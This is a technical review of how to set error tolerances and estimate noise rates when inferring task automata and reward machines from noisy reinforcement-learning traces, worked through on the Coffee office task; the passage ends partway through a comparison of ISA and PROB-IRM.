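# Setting the error tolerance and estimating noise rates when learning task automata from noisy traces

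## Task automata, traces and the three places where errors enter

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, a program that chooses actions in an environment, learns by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and it adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. The textbook theory assumes that reward depends only on the present situation and the action just taken, but in many ordinary tasks it also depends on earlier events. For example, an agent that walks into an office may earn a reward only if it picked up coffee ten steps earlier.

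A task automaton supplies the missing memory. It is a finite-state machine, a diagram of a few states with arrows between them. It takes a sequence of events as input and outputs whether, or how far, the agent has achieved the task. People can draw one by hand, or a computer can infer one from records of past attempts, which helps when nobody can write the task down precisely. But records contain mistakes, and an automaton that fits every mistake describes the wrong task. Whoever runs the inference therefore has to set a tolerance, which is how much of the data the automaton may leave unexplained. If the tolerance is too small, the automaton gains states and arrows that only account for errors. If it is too large, the automaton loses real features of the task, especially those that rarely appear in the data.

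### The Coffee task as an automaton

The standard example, from *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020), is a small office laid out as a grid. The agent moves one cell at a time in the four compass directions. Some cells hold a coffee machine, one is the office, and some are hazards, which hold decorations that break if the agent steps on them. In the Coffee task, the agent has to collect coffee and then reach the office. Stepping on a decoration ends the episode in failure.

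The automaton receives events, which are named occurrences that matter to the task (here coffee, office and hazard), and never the agent's coordinates. An event detector, which the papers call a labelling function, turns each step into the set of events that happened on it. For most steps this set is empty. A trace is the sequence of these sets over one episode. For example, an agent that steps left onto the coffee machine, goes back right and then walks down twice into the office produces the trace {}, {coffee}, {}, {}, {office}.

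Each trace also carries an outcome label, the verdict on the episode. Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues (2020), in *Induction and Exploitation of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish goal, dead-end and incomplete traces, or in plainer words success, failure and unfinished. Their automaton for Coffee has four states:

| Current state | Events on this step | Next state |
|---|---|---|
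| start | coffee, no office | has coffee |
| start | coffee and office together | success |
| start | hazard, no coffee | failure |
| has coffee | office | success |
| has coffee | hazard, no office | failure |

Any other input leaves the state unchanged, and no arrow leads out of success or failure. On the trace above, the automaton passes through the states start, start, has coffee, has coffee, has coffee and success. The last state matches the outcome label, so the automaton and the trace agree.

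A reward machine is a task automaton whose transitions also give rewards. Toro Icarte and colleagues define it by a finite set of states, an initial state, a set of terminal states, a function that gives the next state for each state and set of events, and a function that gives the reward. For Coffee, the reward is 1 on the step from has coffee to success and 0 everywhere else. A reward that depended on the whole history now depends only on the pair (grid cell, machine state), so standard learning methods work on the pair. Reward machines can't express a reward that depends on how many times the agent has visited a cell, since an unlimited count would need unlimited states.

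### Inferring the smallest automaton that fits

Toro Icarte and colleagues mostly assume the machine is given. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues infer it while the agent learns to act. They require a correct automaton to end in success on every success trace, in failure on every failure trace, and in neither on every unfinished trace.

Many automata can agree with all the traces. An automaton with a separate path for each trace would reproduce the records perfectly but be useless on the next episode. The usual remedy is to look for the smallest automaton that agrees with all the traces. An automaton with few states has to reuse them, so it has to capture what the traces have in common.

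Five short traces show how this works, with the empty steps left out:

- coffee, then office: success
- office alone: unfinished
- coffee alone: unfinished
- hazard alone: failure
- coffee, then hazard: failure

The smallest automaton for this task has four states. Without the has coffee state, the automaton would have to be in start after coffee alone, because that trace is neither a success nor a failure. Office would then have to lead from start to success, because coffee followed by office is a success trace. But the trace with office alone also begins in start, and its label is unfinished, so office cannot lead from start to success.

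ISA, the method of Furelos-Blanco and colleagues, passes this search to ILASP, a system that learns logical rules from examples. Whenever the agent produces a trace that the current automaton gets wrong, ISA adds the trace to the set and runs the search again. The algorithm in *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) runs a similar loop for reward machines. It keeps a hypothesis machine and a sample of episodes, infers a new machine from the updated sample, and transfers what the agent has learned from states of the old machine to equivalent states of the new one.

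In the five traces, the arrow from has coffee to failure rests on a single record, coffee then hazard. Without that record, nothing in the data supports the arrow, and a learner that prefers shorter rule sets, as ILASP does, will leave it out. The resulting automaton still moves to failure when an agent steps on a hazard before getting the coffee, but not when it does so afterwards. The strict condition protects against this because one trace is enough to force the arrow in, but a single false record can force in an arrow in the same way.

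### Where the errors come in

A record can be wrong in its events, its outcome label or its reward values. These errors have different sources, and a method that handles one does not automatically handle the others.

Wrong events come from the detector. *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies* (Verginis, Koprulu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in a ten-cell office environment, where the agent must bring coffee to the office without crossing an obstacle. The sensors wrongly detect an obstacle on the coffee cell and a second office next to the real one. On a successful run, the true events are nothing; coffee; nothing; nothing; office, with a reward of 1 at the end. The sensors report nothing; coffee and obstacle; nothing; office; office. The correct reward machine therefore moves to its failure state on the second step and gives no reward, although the agent has earned 1. No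 other reward machine fixes the mismatch, because two cells now look like the office and only one of them gives a reward.

Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, address the same kind of error with a method called PROB-IRM. They describe each detector by its sensitivity, the probability that it fires when the event is present, and its specificity, the probability that it does not fire when the event is absent. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior, the probability that the event happened given the detector's output. Detectors for different events can differ a lot in accuracy. In one small experiment, they trained simple linear classifiers as detectors on 1,000 random episodes and scored them with F1, which falls with both false alarms and misses and equals 1 for a perfect detector. The coffee detector averaged 0.94, the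 office detector 0.72, and the hazard detector, whose misses would matter most for safety, 0.59.

Noisy reward values are a separate source of error. Corazza, Gavran and Neider (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines*, use a mining task in which the agent fetches equipment, digs up gold or platinum and sells it at a market where prices vary. The same sequence of events may yield a reward of 0.95 one time and 1 another time. An ordinary learner then finds either no machine that agrees with the data or a very large one that fits the fluctuations. The paper replaces the single reward on each transition with a probability distribution, and assumes that the agent knows a bound on how far a reward can stray from its mean.

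This method can't handle flipped verdicts in Coffee by treating them as large reward errors. Coffee gives a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise, so covering a reward of 1 that sometimes arrives as 0 requires a bound of 0.5, half the range. An interval that wide also covers a transition whose reward is always 0. Corazza and colleagues require any two reward distributions that fit inside one such interval to have the same mean, but with 5% of successes flipped, the two means are 0.95 and 0.

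Wrong outcome labels are therefore a separate problem, and the reward machine papers mostly assume they do not occur. Parac and colleagues explicitly assume that events are noisy but that the agent knows with certainty when an episode has ended and whether it reached the goal. They consider this reasonable when a supervisor, such as a human, can judge the result accurately. Their review of earlier work on learning under uncertainty covers random transitions, noisy rewards and noisy events, but not wrong outcome labels.

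PROB-IRM also relies heavily on that certainty. It decides when to infer a new machine by comparing the known outcome of an episode with the current machine's estimate of it. It also draws several plausible versions of each noisy trace, ten in the experiments, and gives them all the outcome of the original episode, so a wrong outcome would enter the data ten times. The method can leave some traces unexplained, so it might tolerate a few wrong outcomes, but the experiments vary the accuracy of the sensors and not that of the outcomes.

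In this literature, a "label" is the set of events reported on one step. *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (Parać, Nodari and colleagues, 2024), the first paper on PROB-IRM, therefore deals with noisy events and assumes that the verdicts are correct.

| Work | Events | Outcome labels | Reward values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furelos-Blanco and colleagues | exact | exact | exact |
| Verginis and colleagues | noisy | not used; rewards do the job | exact |
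| Parac and colleagues | noisy | exact | follow from the outcome |
| Corazza and colleagues | exact | not used; rewards do the job | noisy, within a known bound |

### Noise rate, tolerance and a running example

The noise rate is the true frequency of a specified kind of error in the data, measured per step or per trace. The unit matters because a detector that errs on 1% of steps corrupts far more than 1% of long traces, since each step is another chance for an error. The tolerance is a chosen setting that controls how much disagreement with the data the learner may accept, and changing it does not change the data. It can be a share of traces, a penalty for each unexplained trace or a bound on reward values.

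An example, invented for illustration, makes the difference concrete. Suppose there are 1,000 traces of the Coffee task.

- In 50 of them the outcome label is wrong. The events are right, but a success stands in the record as a failure, or the reverse.
- In 8 others the agent collected the coffee, stepped on the hazard and genuinely failed. Events and label are both correct.
- The remaining 942 are correct too. Neither they nor the 50 contain a hazard after the coffee.

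Outcome labels have a noise rate of 5% per trace, and the event detector makes no errors. The tolerance could be zero, 20 or 100 traces.

The correct four-state automaton disagrees with 50 of the 1,000 traces, the flipped ones. Removing the arrow from "has coffee" to "failure" omits the hazard after the coffee from the task description, but raises the number of disagreements only to 58. The 8 additional disagreements are the hazard traces, which are labelled "failure" but now end in "has coffee", meaning unfinished.

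Knowing the noise rate isn't enough to tell which of the two automata is right. If a labeller errs independently on each trace with probability 0.05, the number of wrong labels in a batch of 1,000 has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of √(1000 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 7, so 58 wrong labels would not be unusual. Judged by the count alone, the 8 real failures could be mistaken for labelling errors.

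## What the tolerance setting means in each kind of learner

Of the two candidate automata for the 1,000 Coffee traces, one disagrees with 50 traces and the other with 58. Which one a learner returns depends on a number that someone chose beforehand. Published methods use four kinds of number: a count of labels that may be wrong, a fraction of traces that the result may misclassify, a penalty for each unexplained trace, and a bound on how far a reward may deviate from its mean. People have very different grounds for choosing these numbers.

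### A count of flipped labels

The count comes from research on deterministic finite automata (DFAs), which either accept or reject a string of symbols. The learner receives strings labeled positive or negative and, as with task automata, looks for the smallest DFA that agrees with the labels. Ulyantsev, Zakirzyanov and Shalyto (2016), in *Symmetry Breaking Predicates for SAT-based DFA Identification*, assume that random errors flipped at most K of the labels.

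Their program fixes the number of states and passes the problem to a SAT solver, a general tool that either finds a way to meet a set of yes-or-no conditions or proves that there is none. The solver can choose K labels that the automaton doesn't have to match. The automaton may still match some or all of them, so K is only an upper limit on mismatches. Among automata of the same size, one with no mismatches and one with K mismatches are equally acceptable.

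In the experiments, K is set from the known amount of noise added to the data. The noisy DFA competition at GECCO 2004, an evolutionary computation conference, flipped exactly 10% of the training labels, so the right K was 10% of the number of strings. Ulyantsev and colleagues also flip a fixed percentage of labels in their own test data. They stay between 1% and 4% because above 4% an evolutionary algorithm, which improves candidate automata by random changes, clearly outperforms their method.

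A SAT solver can prove that no automaton of a given size fits within K flips, while an evolutionary search that finds no such automaton may have missed one that exists. To test this, Ulyantsev and colleagues generated strings from an automaton with one more state than the solver was allowed. Ruling out every five-state automaton took 11.6 seconds on average with K at 1% of the strings and 46.4 seconds at 2%. For six states, the times were 110 and 582 seconds. For seven states, the proof took 995 seconds at 1%, and at 2% fewer than half of the 100 runs finished within the 1,800-second limit.

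A solver's proof that no automaton of a given size fits the traces holds only for the K it was given. If the data contain more than K flips, the solver may correctly prove that no automaton of the true size fits, and a search for the smallest automaton then skips that size.

A task DFA has only two verdicts, so if it accepts successes, it treats failed and unfinished episodes alike, as "not a success". In the Coffee data, deleting the arrow from "has coffee" to "failure" would then cause no extra disagreements, because the 8 hazard traces would end in "has coffee" and still be correctly classified as "not a success". To count these traces as disagreements, the learner needs a third verdict that separates failed from unfinished episodes. The Coffee figures below are for a learner with all three verdicts.

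### A misclassified fraction

Linear temporal logic describes sequences with words such as "eventually", "always" and "until", and software can translate its formulas over finite traces into DFAs. In *A Scalable Anytime Algorithm for Learning Fragments of Linear Temporal Logic*, Raha, Roy and colleagues (2021) give the example of a robot that empties office wastebins. A formula for its task requires it to visit the office, later visit the trash container, and never enter the wet area.

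Gaglione, Neider and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Linear Temporal Properties from Noisy Data*, learn such formulas from positive and negative traces. The user supplies a threshold κ between 0 and 1, and the learner returns the smallest formula that misclassifies at most that fraction of the traces. As with automata, preferring small formulas rules out a very long one that merely reproduces the traces.

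The search starts with formulas of size 1 and works upwards. At each size, a solver finds the formula with the fewest mistakes, and the search stops as soon as that formula's error is within κ. So κ determines the size of the formula, but the formula still makes as few mistakes as possible for that size. The K method instead accepts any automaton under the ceiling.

A threshold κ allows up to κN mistakes in N traces, rounded down, so a 5% threshold allows 50 mistakes in 1,000 traces and none in 12. This matters for reading the experiments of Gaglione and colleagues, who built 148 samples of 12 to 1,000 traces from known formulas, made a second version of each with up to 5% of the labels flipped, and gave each run 900 seconds. Their average formula sizes include only the runs that finished.

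| κ | Clean data: timeouts | Clean data: formula size | Flipped labels: timeouts | Flipped labels: formula size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (earlier exact method) | 36 of 148 | 3.76 | 124 of 148 | 5.96 |
| 0.1% | 47 of 148 | 3.47 | 130 of 148 | 4.89 |
| 5% | 27 of 148 | 2.86 | 87 of 148 | 2.95 |
| 10% | 26 of 148 | 2.59 | 40 of 148 | 2.54 |

A 0.1% tolerance allows no mistakes on a sample with fewer than 1,000 traces, so this row is nearly the exact problem with a slower solver. At 5%, the original formula always qualifies, because the experimenters flipped at most 5% of the labels. They could choose this tolerance because they had added the noise themselves.

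In the columns for clean data, the average formula shrinks as κ rises even though every label is correct, so κ does more than absorb errors. The results include running times and formula sizes but not how often the learner recovered the formula behind the data, so they can't show which κ was best.

Raha and colleagues call the same threshold ε and run their tool at 1%, 5% and 10%. They reuse the 256 samples from their noise-free comparison and do not describe flipping any labels in them. Their tool is faster than the κ method at all three settings, but this does not help with choosing a threshold.

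In *Learning Temporal Logic Properties* (Gaglione, Roy and colleagues, 2022), κ limits the percentage of traces a formula may misclassify, whatever the cause. The paper calls it the percentage of noise to tolerate, but one of its experiments shows that this description is too narrow. Gaglione, Roy and colleagues took 300 traces of a robot that pushes objects, half from one strategy and half from others, and looked for a formula that tells the two groups apart. A formula of size 2 misclassified 19.33% of the traces and took 37 seconds to find. A formula of size 3 misclassified 15.67% and took 38 minutes. Nobody had flipped any labels, so many of the mistakes may arise because a short formula can't capture the strategy. Setting κ to 20% gives the size-2 formula, and setting it to 16% gives the size-3 formula.

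The algorithm of the 2021 paper also accepts a weight for each trace, with the weights adding up to 1, and κ then limits the total weight of the misclassified traces. Equal weights give the plain fraction of misclassified traces, which can mislead when one label is rare. With 1 positive trace and 99 negative ones, the formula "false", which no trace satisfies, misclassifies only 1% of the sample. If the positive trace carries half of the weight, the same formula has a loss of 50%.

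A faster variant in the same paper builds a decision tree. Each node holds a small formula that splits the traces into two groups, and a branch stops growing when one of the labels makes up at most κ of its group. The whole tree then misclassifies at most κ of the data, but the tolerance applies to each group separately. For example, 8 failures among 1,000 traces are 0.8% of the data. If a split puts them in a group of 100, they are 8% of that group, which exceeds a κ of 5%, so the branch keeps growing. The drawback is that the formulas can become much larger. On the data with flipped labels and κ at 5%, the loosest splitting rule cut the timeouts from 87 to 38 but increased the average formula size from 2.95 to 56.55.

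Repeated traces also make the tolerance harder to interpret. Gaglione and colleagues assume that no trace appears with both labels, and Ulyantsev and colleagues allow at most one flip for each distinct string. Task data easily break these assumptions. With the empty steps left out, most successful Coffee runs are the same trace, coffee and then office, so one flipped label puts that trace in the data as both a success and a failure. If 20 of 400 copies have the wrong label, a learner could count 20 mistakes in 400 traces or one contradictory trace, and the same κ would mean something different in each case.

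### A price for each unexplained trace

PROB-IRM, the method of Parac and colleagues, sets no limit on the number of unexplained traces. It passes the traces to ILASP, which scores each candidate set of rules by adding the length of the rules to the penalties of the traces they leave unexplained, then selects the set with the lowest score. A trace with an infinite penalty must be explained, as every trace must be in noise-free learning.

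In a small example from the paper, a rule of length 2 explains both records. ILASP must return the rule if the penalties are infinite, but with a penalty of 1 for each record it returns no rules, because that leaves one record unexplained and scores 1, while the rule scores 2.

PROB-IRM calculates the penalty of each distinct event sequence as

penalty = (1 / n) × (k + w × m)

Here n is the number of examples with the same verdict, so an unexplained trace with a rare verdict carries a larger penalty. The count k is how often the sequence came up when PROB-IRM sampled plausible versions of the noisy traces, so repeated traces keep their weight. The count m is how often the sequence came up among examples that PROB-IRM generates from its current reward machine, and w sets how much those examples matter. A separate setting, the penalty budget, fixes the total of all penalties. Doubling the budget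 doubles the penalty for every unexplained trace relative to the penalty for a longer rule.

Someone therefore has to choose w and the budget, and Parac and colleagues found theirs by random search on the Coffee task. Detector accuracy affects the penalties only through the sampled traces, and no formula relates the budget to a noise rate.

For flipped outcome labels, there is such a formula. Suppose each label is wrong with probability η (eta), independently of the others, and an automaton disagrees with D of the N traces. If that automaton describes the true task, then the D labels are the flipped ones, and the probability of the recorded labels is

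η^D × (1 − η)^(N − D)

Taking the logarithm and changing the sign turns this probability into a cost:

D × log((1 − η)/η) − N × log(1 − η)

The last term is the same for every automaton, so it doesn't affect the choice. Each disagreement adds a penalty of log((1 − η)/η). If an automaton's prior probability also falls by a fixed factor with each additional piece, the most probable automaton given the traces is the one with the lowest sum of size and disagreement penalties. This sum has the same form as ILASP's score.

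With natural logarithms, the penalty is measured in nats, and a penalty of 1 nat makes something about 2.7 times less probable. At a noise rate of 5%, the penalty for one disagreement is log 19, or 2.94 nats. At 30% it is only 0.85 nats, because wrong labels are common and one more is little evidence against the automaton. The penalty is zero at 50%, where the labels are completely random, and it grows without limit as the noise rate approaches zero.

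Comparing this penalty with an automaton's size requires a penalty for size, also in nats. Suppose each additional arrow makes an automaton's prior probability 50 times lower. Each arrow then adds a penalty of log 50, or 3.9 nats, and is worth adding once it explains enough traces to offset that penalty.

| Noise rate | Cost of one disagreement | Traces needed to justify an arrow |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.60 nats | 1 |
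| 5% | 2.94 nats | 2 |
| 10% | 2.20 nats | 2 |
| 30% | 0.85 nats | 5 |

In the Coffee data, the arrow from "has coffee" to "failure" explains 8 traces. At 5% noise, leaving them unexplained adds 8 × 2.94 = 23.6 nats of penalty, while the arrow adds 3.9, so the learner keeps the arrow. The labels are 19^8, or about 17 billion, times more probable with the arrow than without it. The total of 58 wrong labels looked unremarkable in the previous section because it combined these 8 traces with the 50 flips. The flips add the same penalty with or without the arrow, so only the 8 traces affect the comparison.

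This result assumes that labelling errors are independent. A labeller who misjudges one kind of episode every time produces consistent wrong labels, and the formula treats eight of them as strong evidence. PROB-IRM also draws ten versions of each episode, so an unadjusted penalty would count one episode as ten independent ones, and the penalty per version would have to be a tenth as large. The formula covers only wrong verdicts, whereas PROB-IRM assumes correct verdicts and noisy events. It is an example of a well-founded penalty, but it does not give PROB-IRM's budget.

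The penalty for a disagreement also depends on the number of verdicts. If there are three verdicts and errors are split equally between the two wrong ones, each wrong verdict has probability η/2, and the penalty is log(2(1 − η)/η), or 3.64 nats when η is 5%.

### Why a known noise rate does not settle K

Suppose a user has 1,000 traces and knows that each label is wrong with probability 5%. Setting K = 50 matches the average number of flipped labels, but the actual number varies between datasets with a standard deviation of 6.9.

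With K = 50, the limit is too small whenever 51 or more labels are wrong, which happens in about 46% of datasets. The correct automaton then exceeds the limit, and the learner has to return something else. Collecting more traces does not help if K stays at exactly 5% of them, because the number of wrong labels exceeds its average in close to half of datasets, whatever their size.

A more careful user adds two standard deviations and sets K to 64. This is too small in only about 2% of datasets, but on average it allows 14 more disagreements than there are wrong labels. In the running example, exactly 50 labels are wrong. The automaton without the hazard arrow has 58 disagreements, so K = 64 no longer excludes it.

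The spare allowance changes with the amount of data. The table uses the same rule, the average plus two standard deviations, rounded up:

| Traces | Average flips | Standard deviation | K | Average spare | K as a share of traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 2.2 | 10 | 5 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 6.9 | 64 | 14 | 6.4% |
| 10,000 | 500 | 21.8 | 544 | 44 | 5.4% |
| 100,000 | 5,000 | 68.9 | 5,138 | 138 | 5.1% |

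As the dataset grows, the spare allowance covers more traces but a smaller share of the data. An event that occurs in 0.8% of traces, like the hazard after the coffee, turns up about 8 times in 1,000 traces, which is fewer than the 14 spare disagreements. In 10,000 traces it turns up about 80 times, against 44 spare disagreements. The two numbers are equal at around 3,000 traces. Below that size, a K chosen in this way leaves enough spare disagreements, on average, to cover every occurrence of the event.

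This difficulty does not arise in the GECCO data, which had exactly 10% of the labels flipped, or with the generator of Ulyantsev and colleagues, which also flips a set percentage. In both cases the right K was a known whole number. When labels go wrong independently, the number of errors varies, so even a perfect estimate of the noise rate does not give the user the exact K.

A penalty avoids the problem because it does not depend on the total number of flips. It is also less sensitive to a wrong estimate of the rate. If a user estimates the rate at 10% when it is 5%, K doubles from 50 to 100, while the penalty per disagreement falls by only a quarter, from 2.94 to 2.20 nats.

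### A bound on how far rewards spread

Stochastic reward machines use a different kind of tolerance. Corazza and colleagues let each reward deviate a little from its expected value, but they require the machine to explain every trace. A trace agrees with a machine if each reward in it lies within the tolerance ε_c of the mean that the machine gives for that step. A single reward outside this range makes the learner revise its machine.

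Corazza and colleagues define ε_c exactly, as half the width of the widest reward distribution in the task. They assume it is known because sensors come with a specified measurement tolerance, so the value can come from the manufacturer instead of the traces. In their Mining task, they note that the spread of market prices has a natural bound. Of the four settings, only ε_c has a source outside the data and the experiment.

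Even when the bound is known, noise on one reward could hide a real difference from another. The method therefore requires any two reward distributions that fit inside one interval of width 2ε_c to have the same mean. Corazza and colleagues give a pair that violates this requirement, with one reward spread evenly between 0.1 and 0.2 and another between 0 and 1. The wider distribution makes ε_c equal to 0.5, so an interval of width 1 covers both, although their means are 0.15 and 0.5. A pair spread evenly between 0.1 and 0.9 and between 0 and 1 meets the requirement, because both means are 0.5 and the learner loses nothing by treating them as one.

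The example also shows that a single ε_c applies to the whole machine. One very noisy reward widens the allowance for every precise one.

In Mining, the mean reward is 1 for selling gold and 1.1 for selling platinum. Suppose each reward varies by at most h from its mean. Gold rewards then lie between 1 − h and 1 + h, and platinum rewards between 1.1 − h and 1.1 + h. Together they span a range of width 2h + 0.1.

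If the agent knows the correct bound, ε_c = h, each interval has width 2h and can't cover both the gold and platinum reward ranges. This holds even when the noise is so much larger than the gap of 0.1 that the ranges overlap almost completely. But if ε_c is too large by 0.05 or more, an interval centred on 1.05 covers every gold and platinum reward. For example, if prices vary by ±0.1, the correct bound is 0.1, and 0.15 is already too wide.

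The learner looks for the smallest machine consistent with the traces. With the correct bound, it needs separate states for "has gold" and "has platinum" because the two lead to different rewards at the market. With the over-wide bound, one state for "has ore" is enough. The algorithm estimates each transition's mean reward as the midpoint between the highest and lowest rewards observed on it, so the merged transition has an estimated reward of about 1.05. The agent then has no reason to prefer platinum and will bring whichever ore is closer.

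More data does not correct this, because all later rewards from both ores also lie within the interval and never contradict the merged machine. An error of less than 0.05 is milder, because it only delays the separation. Even with the correct bound, the learner can tell the ores apart only after it has seen a platinum reward and a gold reward more than 2ε_c apart.

If prices are spread evenly and vary by 0.1, this takes about four sales of each ore on average. With ε_c set to 0.14 instead of 0.1, it takes about twenty. If the bound is too small, there may be no machine that agrees with the data, which is the same problem ordinary reward machines have with noisy rewards.

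Corazza and colleagues compare their method, on Mining and on a farming task called Harvest, with a simpler baseline that replays each surprising trace many times and averages the rewards. To decide how many replays it needs, the baseline requires the smallest gap between two different mean rewards as well as ε_c. In Mining that gap is the 0.1 between gold and platinum, which a user who is still trying to learn the reward structure is unlikely to know.

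## When the tolerance is too low: spurious states

A learner with a tolerance of zero treats every record as correct, so its automaton has to reproduce the mistakes too. If a wrong trace has the same events as another trace but a different outcome, no automaton fits both. Otherwise, the learner can usually fit the wrong trace by adding a spurious state, which exists only to fit an error. A tolerance above zero but below the number of errors causes the same problems to a lesser degree, because the learner still has to fit the errors beyond the tolerance.

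### One wrong verdict in the Coffee task

Contradictions are the simpler case. An automaton always reaches the same state after the same events. Suppose the agent collects coffee and reaches the office in two episodes, and the supervisor labels one a success and the other a failure. Both traces end in the same state however many states the automaton has, and that state can't be both success and failure. A detector error can cause the same conflict. If the detector misses the coffee on a successful run, the trace contains only the office and is labeled a success, which contradicts any correct trace in which the agent entered the office without coffee and had not finished the task.

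To see how a spurious state arises, suppose the learner has six correct traces: coffee then office (success), office alone (unfinished), coffee alone (unfinished), hazard alone (failure), coffee then hazard (failure), and office then coffee (unfinished). The smallest automaton that fits them is the correct one, which has the states start, has coffee, success and failure.

In the next episode the agent happens to walk through the office, fetches the coffee and brings it back. This is a success, but the supervisor records a failure. The learner now needs a state for the moment after "office, coffee" from which office leads to failure. None of the four existing states works:

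- From start, office must lead to an unfinished state, because of the trace with office alone.
- From has coffee, office must lead to success.
- Success and failure are final, but the trace "office, coffee" is unfinished.

So the learner adds a fifth state, and two five-state automata fit the data. In one, entering the office too early leads to the new state, where coffee changes nothing and the next visit to the office is a failure. In the other, entering the office leads from the "start" state to the "has coffee" state, so an agent that enters the office, leaves and enters again reaches success without touching the coffee machine. A learner that minimises only the number of states could return either one.

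Later episodes make things worse:

| Trace added | Recorded outcome | States in the smallest automaton that fits |
|---|---|---|
| (the six correct traces) | | 4 |
| office, coffee, office | failure (wrong) | 5 |
| office, office | unfinished (correct) | 6 |
| office, coffee, office | success (correct) | none fits |

The trace "office, office" rules out both five-state automata, since one classifies it as a failure and the other as a success. If the agent repeats the original route and the supervisor judges it correctly, the new verdict contradicts the first. In PROB-IRM, Parac and colleagues merge immediate repeats of an event before learning, which would avoid the sixth state, but the wrong verdict would still force a fifth.

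A false alarm can also make the automaton miss a real feature of the task. Suppose the detector wrongly reports a hazard on a successful run, so the trace reads "coffee, hazard, office: success". If the data contain no genuine hazard after the coffee, the automaton fits this trace by ignoring hazards once the agent has coffee. When the agent later breaks a decoration while carrying coffee, the correct trace contradicts the false one. Zero tolerance protects rare events only if no error involves them.

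Whether errors lead to contradictions or spurious states depends on how often traces repeat. If the trace "coffee, office" appears 400 times and each verdict is wrong with probability 5%, the chance that all 400 verdicts agree is about one in 800 million, so a strict learner will almost certainly hit a contradiction and return nothing. Long traces from noisy detectors rarely repeat exactly, so the learner adds states to fit the errors instead. This is harder to notice because the learner returns an automaton that agrees with every record.

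There is no useful limit on this growth. Gaglione and colleagues show that if no trace appears with both labels, some temporal-logic formula classifies every trace correctly, but its size can be on the order of the square of the number of traces times the length of the longest trace. For 1,000 traces of 15 steps, that is about 15 million.

### What the extra states do to the agent

The agent learns a value for each action in each combination of grid cell and automaton state. The office grid of Parac and colleagues has 108 cells and four actions. The correct Coffee automaton has two non-final states, so the value table has 864 entries. The six-state automaton has four non-final states and needs 1,728 entries, although the real task doesn't require the agent to distinguish the new states from the old ones.

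QRM, a version of Q-learning for reward machines, lessens this problem by updating the values for every machine state after each step. But as Corazza and colleagues explain, it takes the rewards for these updates from the machine and not from the environment, so if the machine is wrong, the agent learns the wrong goal. With the five-state automaton that treats the office as coffee, the agent learns to enter the office twice.

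Reward shaping, which adds small rewards for progress, can strengthen the mistake. PROB-IRM gives each state a potential equal to the number of states minus the shortest distance to success. In that five-state automaton, the potential is 3 for "start" and 4 for "has coffee". With the discount factor of 0.99 from the paper's experiments, the first step into the office earns a bonus of 0.99 × 4 − 3 = 0.96. This shaping doesn't change which behaviour is best for a given machine, so it can't correct a machine that rewards the wrong behaviour.

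A strict learner also relearns when it shouldn't. If 5% of verdicts are wrong, an agent with the correct automaton meets a contradicting trace every 20 episodes on average, and a strict learner replaces that automaton with a wrong one. Relearning can also discard what the agent has learned. The method of Corazza and colleagues resets its value estimates after each contradiction, and PROB-IRM resets the whole policy after each new machine. To avoid constant resets, PROB-IRM relearns only when the average error since the last update exceeds a threshold, and adopts the new machine only if it scores better than the old one.

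Searching for a larger machine also takes longer. In Corazza and colleagues' encoding, the number of variables for the arrows is the number of states squared times the number of possible sets of events. Their Mining task has five events and so 32 possible sets, which means the true five-state machine needs 800 of these variables and a ten-state machine needs 3,200. The solver also has to rule out every smaller size before it tries ten states.

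### Formula sizes with and without a tolerance

Gaglione and colleagues made an early measurement of this growth in 2021, defining a formula's size as its number of distinct subformulas. The exact learner's formulas were 59% larger on average with flipped labels than on clean data. For the learner that tolerates 5% misclassification, the difference was only 3%.

Running times also rose on flipped data. The exact learner's average rose from 293 seconds on clean data to 781 on flipped data, and the tolerant learner's rose from 218 to 549. With a 10% tolerance, the average rose only from 212 to 276 seconds. These averages appear to count each timeout as the full 900 seconds.

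The 59% compares the 112 clean samples that the exact learner finished with the 24 flipped samples it finished, so it doesn't measure growth on the same samples. A sample that needs a very large formula is more likely to time out and drop out of the average, so the figure probably understates the problem. Some of the 24 may also have contained no wrong labels, since 5% of a sample with fewer than 20 traces is less than one trace.

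### Noisy rewards in Mining and Harvest

Corazza and colleagues (2022) tested what happens when a learner requires every reward to match exactly. Their exact-matching learner was JIRP, a 2019 algorithm that infers a reward machine while the agent learns to act. They compared it with their own method, stochastic reward machine inference (SRMI), which allows rewards to vary within a known bound, and with the baseline that replays traces and averages the rewards. They ran each algorithm 10 times on each task and mainly measured the average reward over the last 100 episodes.

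Suppose two agents in Mining sell the same ore at different prices, and one of them took an extra step on the way. Their event sequences differ by one empty step, so an ordinary reward machine can fit both prices by using states to count steps, even though the task doesn't depend on that count.

SRMI learned the optimal policy faster than the baseline, which replayed each surprising trace 20 times. JIRP timed out while trying larger and larger machines. When Corazza and colleagues removed the noise from the rewards, all three algorithms performed equally well, so the difficulty of Mining itself doesn't explain the timeouts.

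In Harvest, the agent has to plant, water, harvest and sell, in that order, and the average reward depends on the crop's condition at harvest. The event on each step is the full transition between conditions, so the agent rarely sees the same sequence twice. The baseline needed only five samples of each trace but got stuck trying to collect them, and JIRP timed out again. SRMI learned the optimal policy. Without noise, the three algorithms again did equally well.

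Both tasks are small, and the results include only rewards and timeouts, not the number of spurious states JIRP had added when it ran out of time. Still, the noise-free runs are strong evidence that exact matching caused the timeouts.

### Noisy detectors: ISA against PROB-IRM

In their October 2026 paper, Parac and colleagues test the same issue with wrong events. They compare PROB-IRM with ISA, which must explain every trace. PROB-IRM would reduce to ISA if its penalties were infinite, so the comparison is largely between a finite penalty and zero tolerance. Both agents learned their policies with PPO, a neural network method.

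Parac and colleagues ran experiments on three office tasks, each on five sets of ten random maps, and three tasks in WaterWorld, where the agent moves among floating coloured balls and has to touch certain colours. They added noise only to the detector for the first event the task requires, or to two detectors when coffee and mail could come in either order. They set the confidence of these detectors, the probability that a reported event really happened, to 1.0, 0.9 or 0.8.

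| Task | ISA, confidence 1.0 | ISA, confidence 0.9 and 0.8 | PROB-IRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee, then office | good | much worse | solves it at all three levels |
| Coffee and mail, then office | good | worse than on Coffee | solves it at all three levels |
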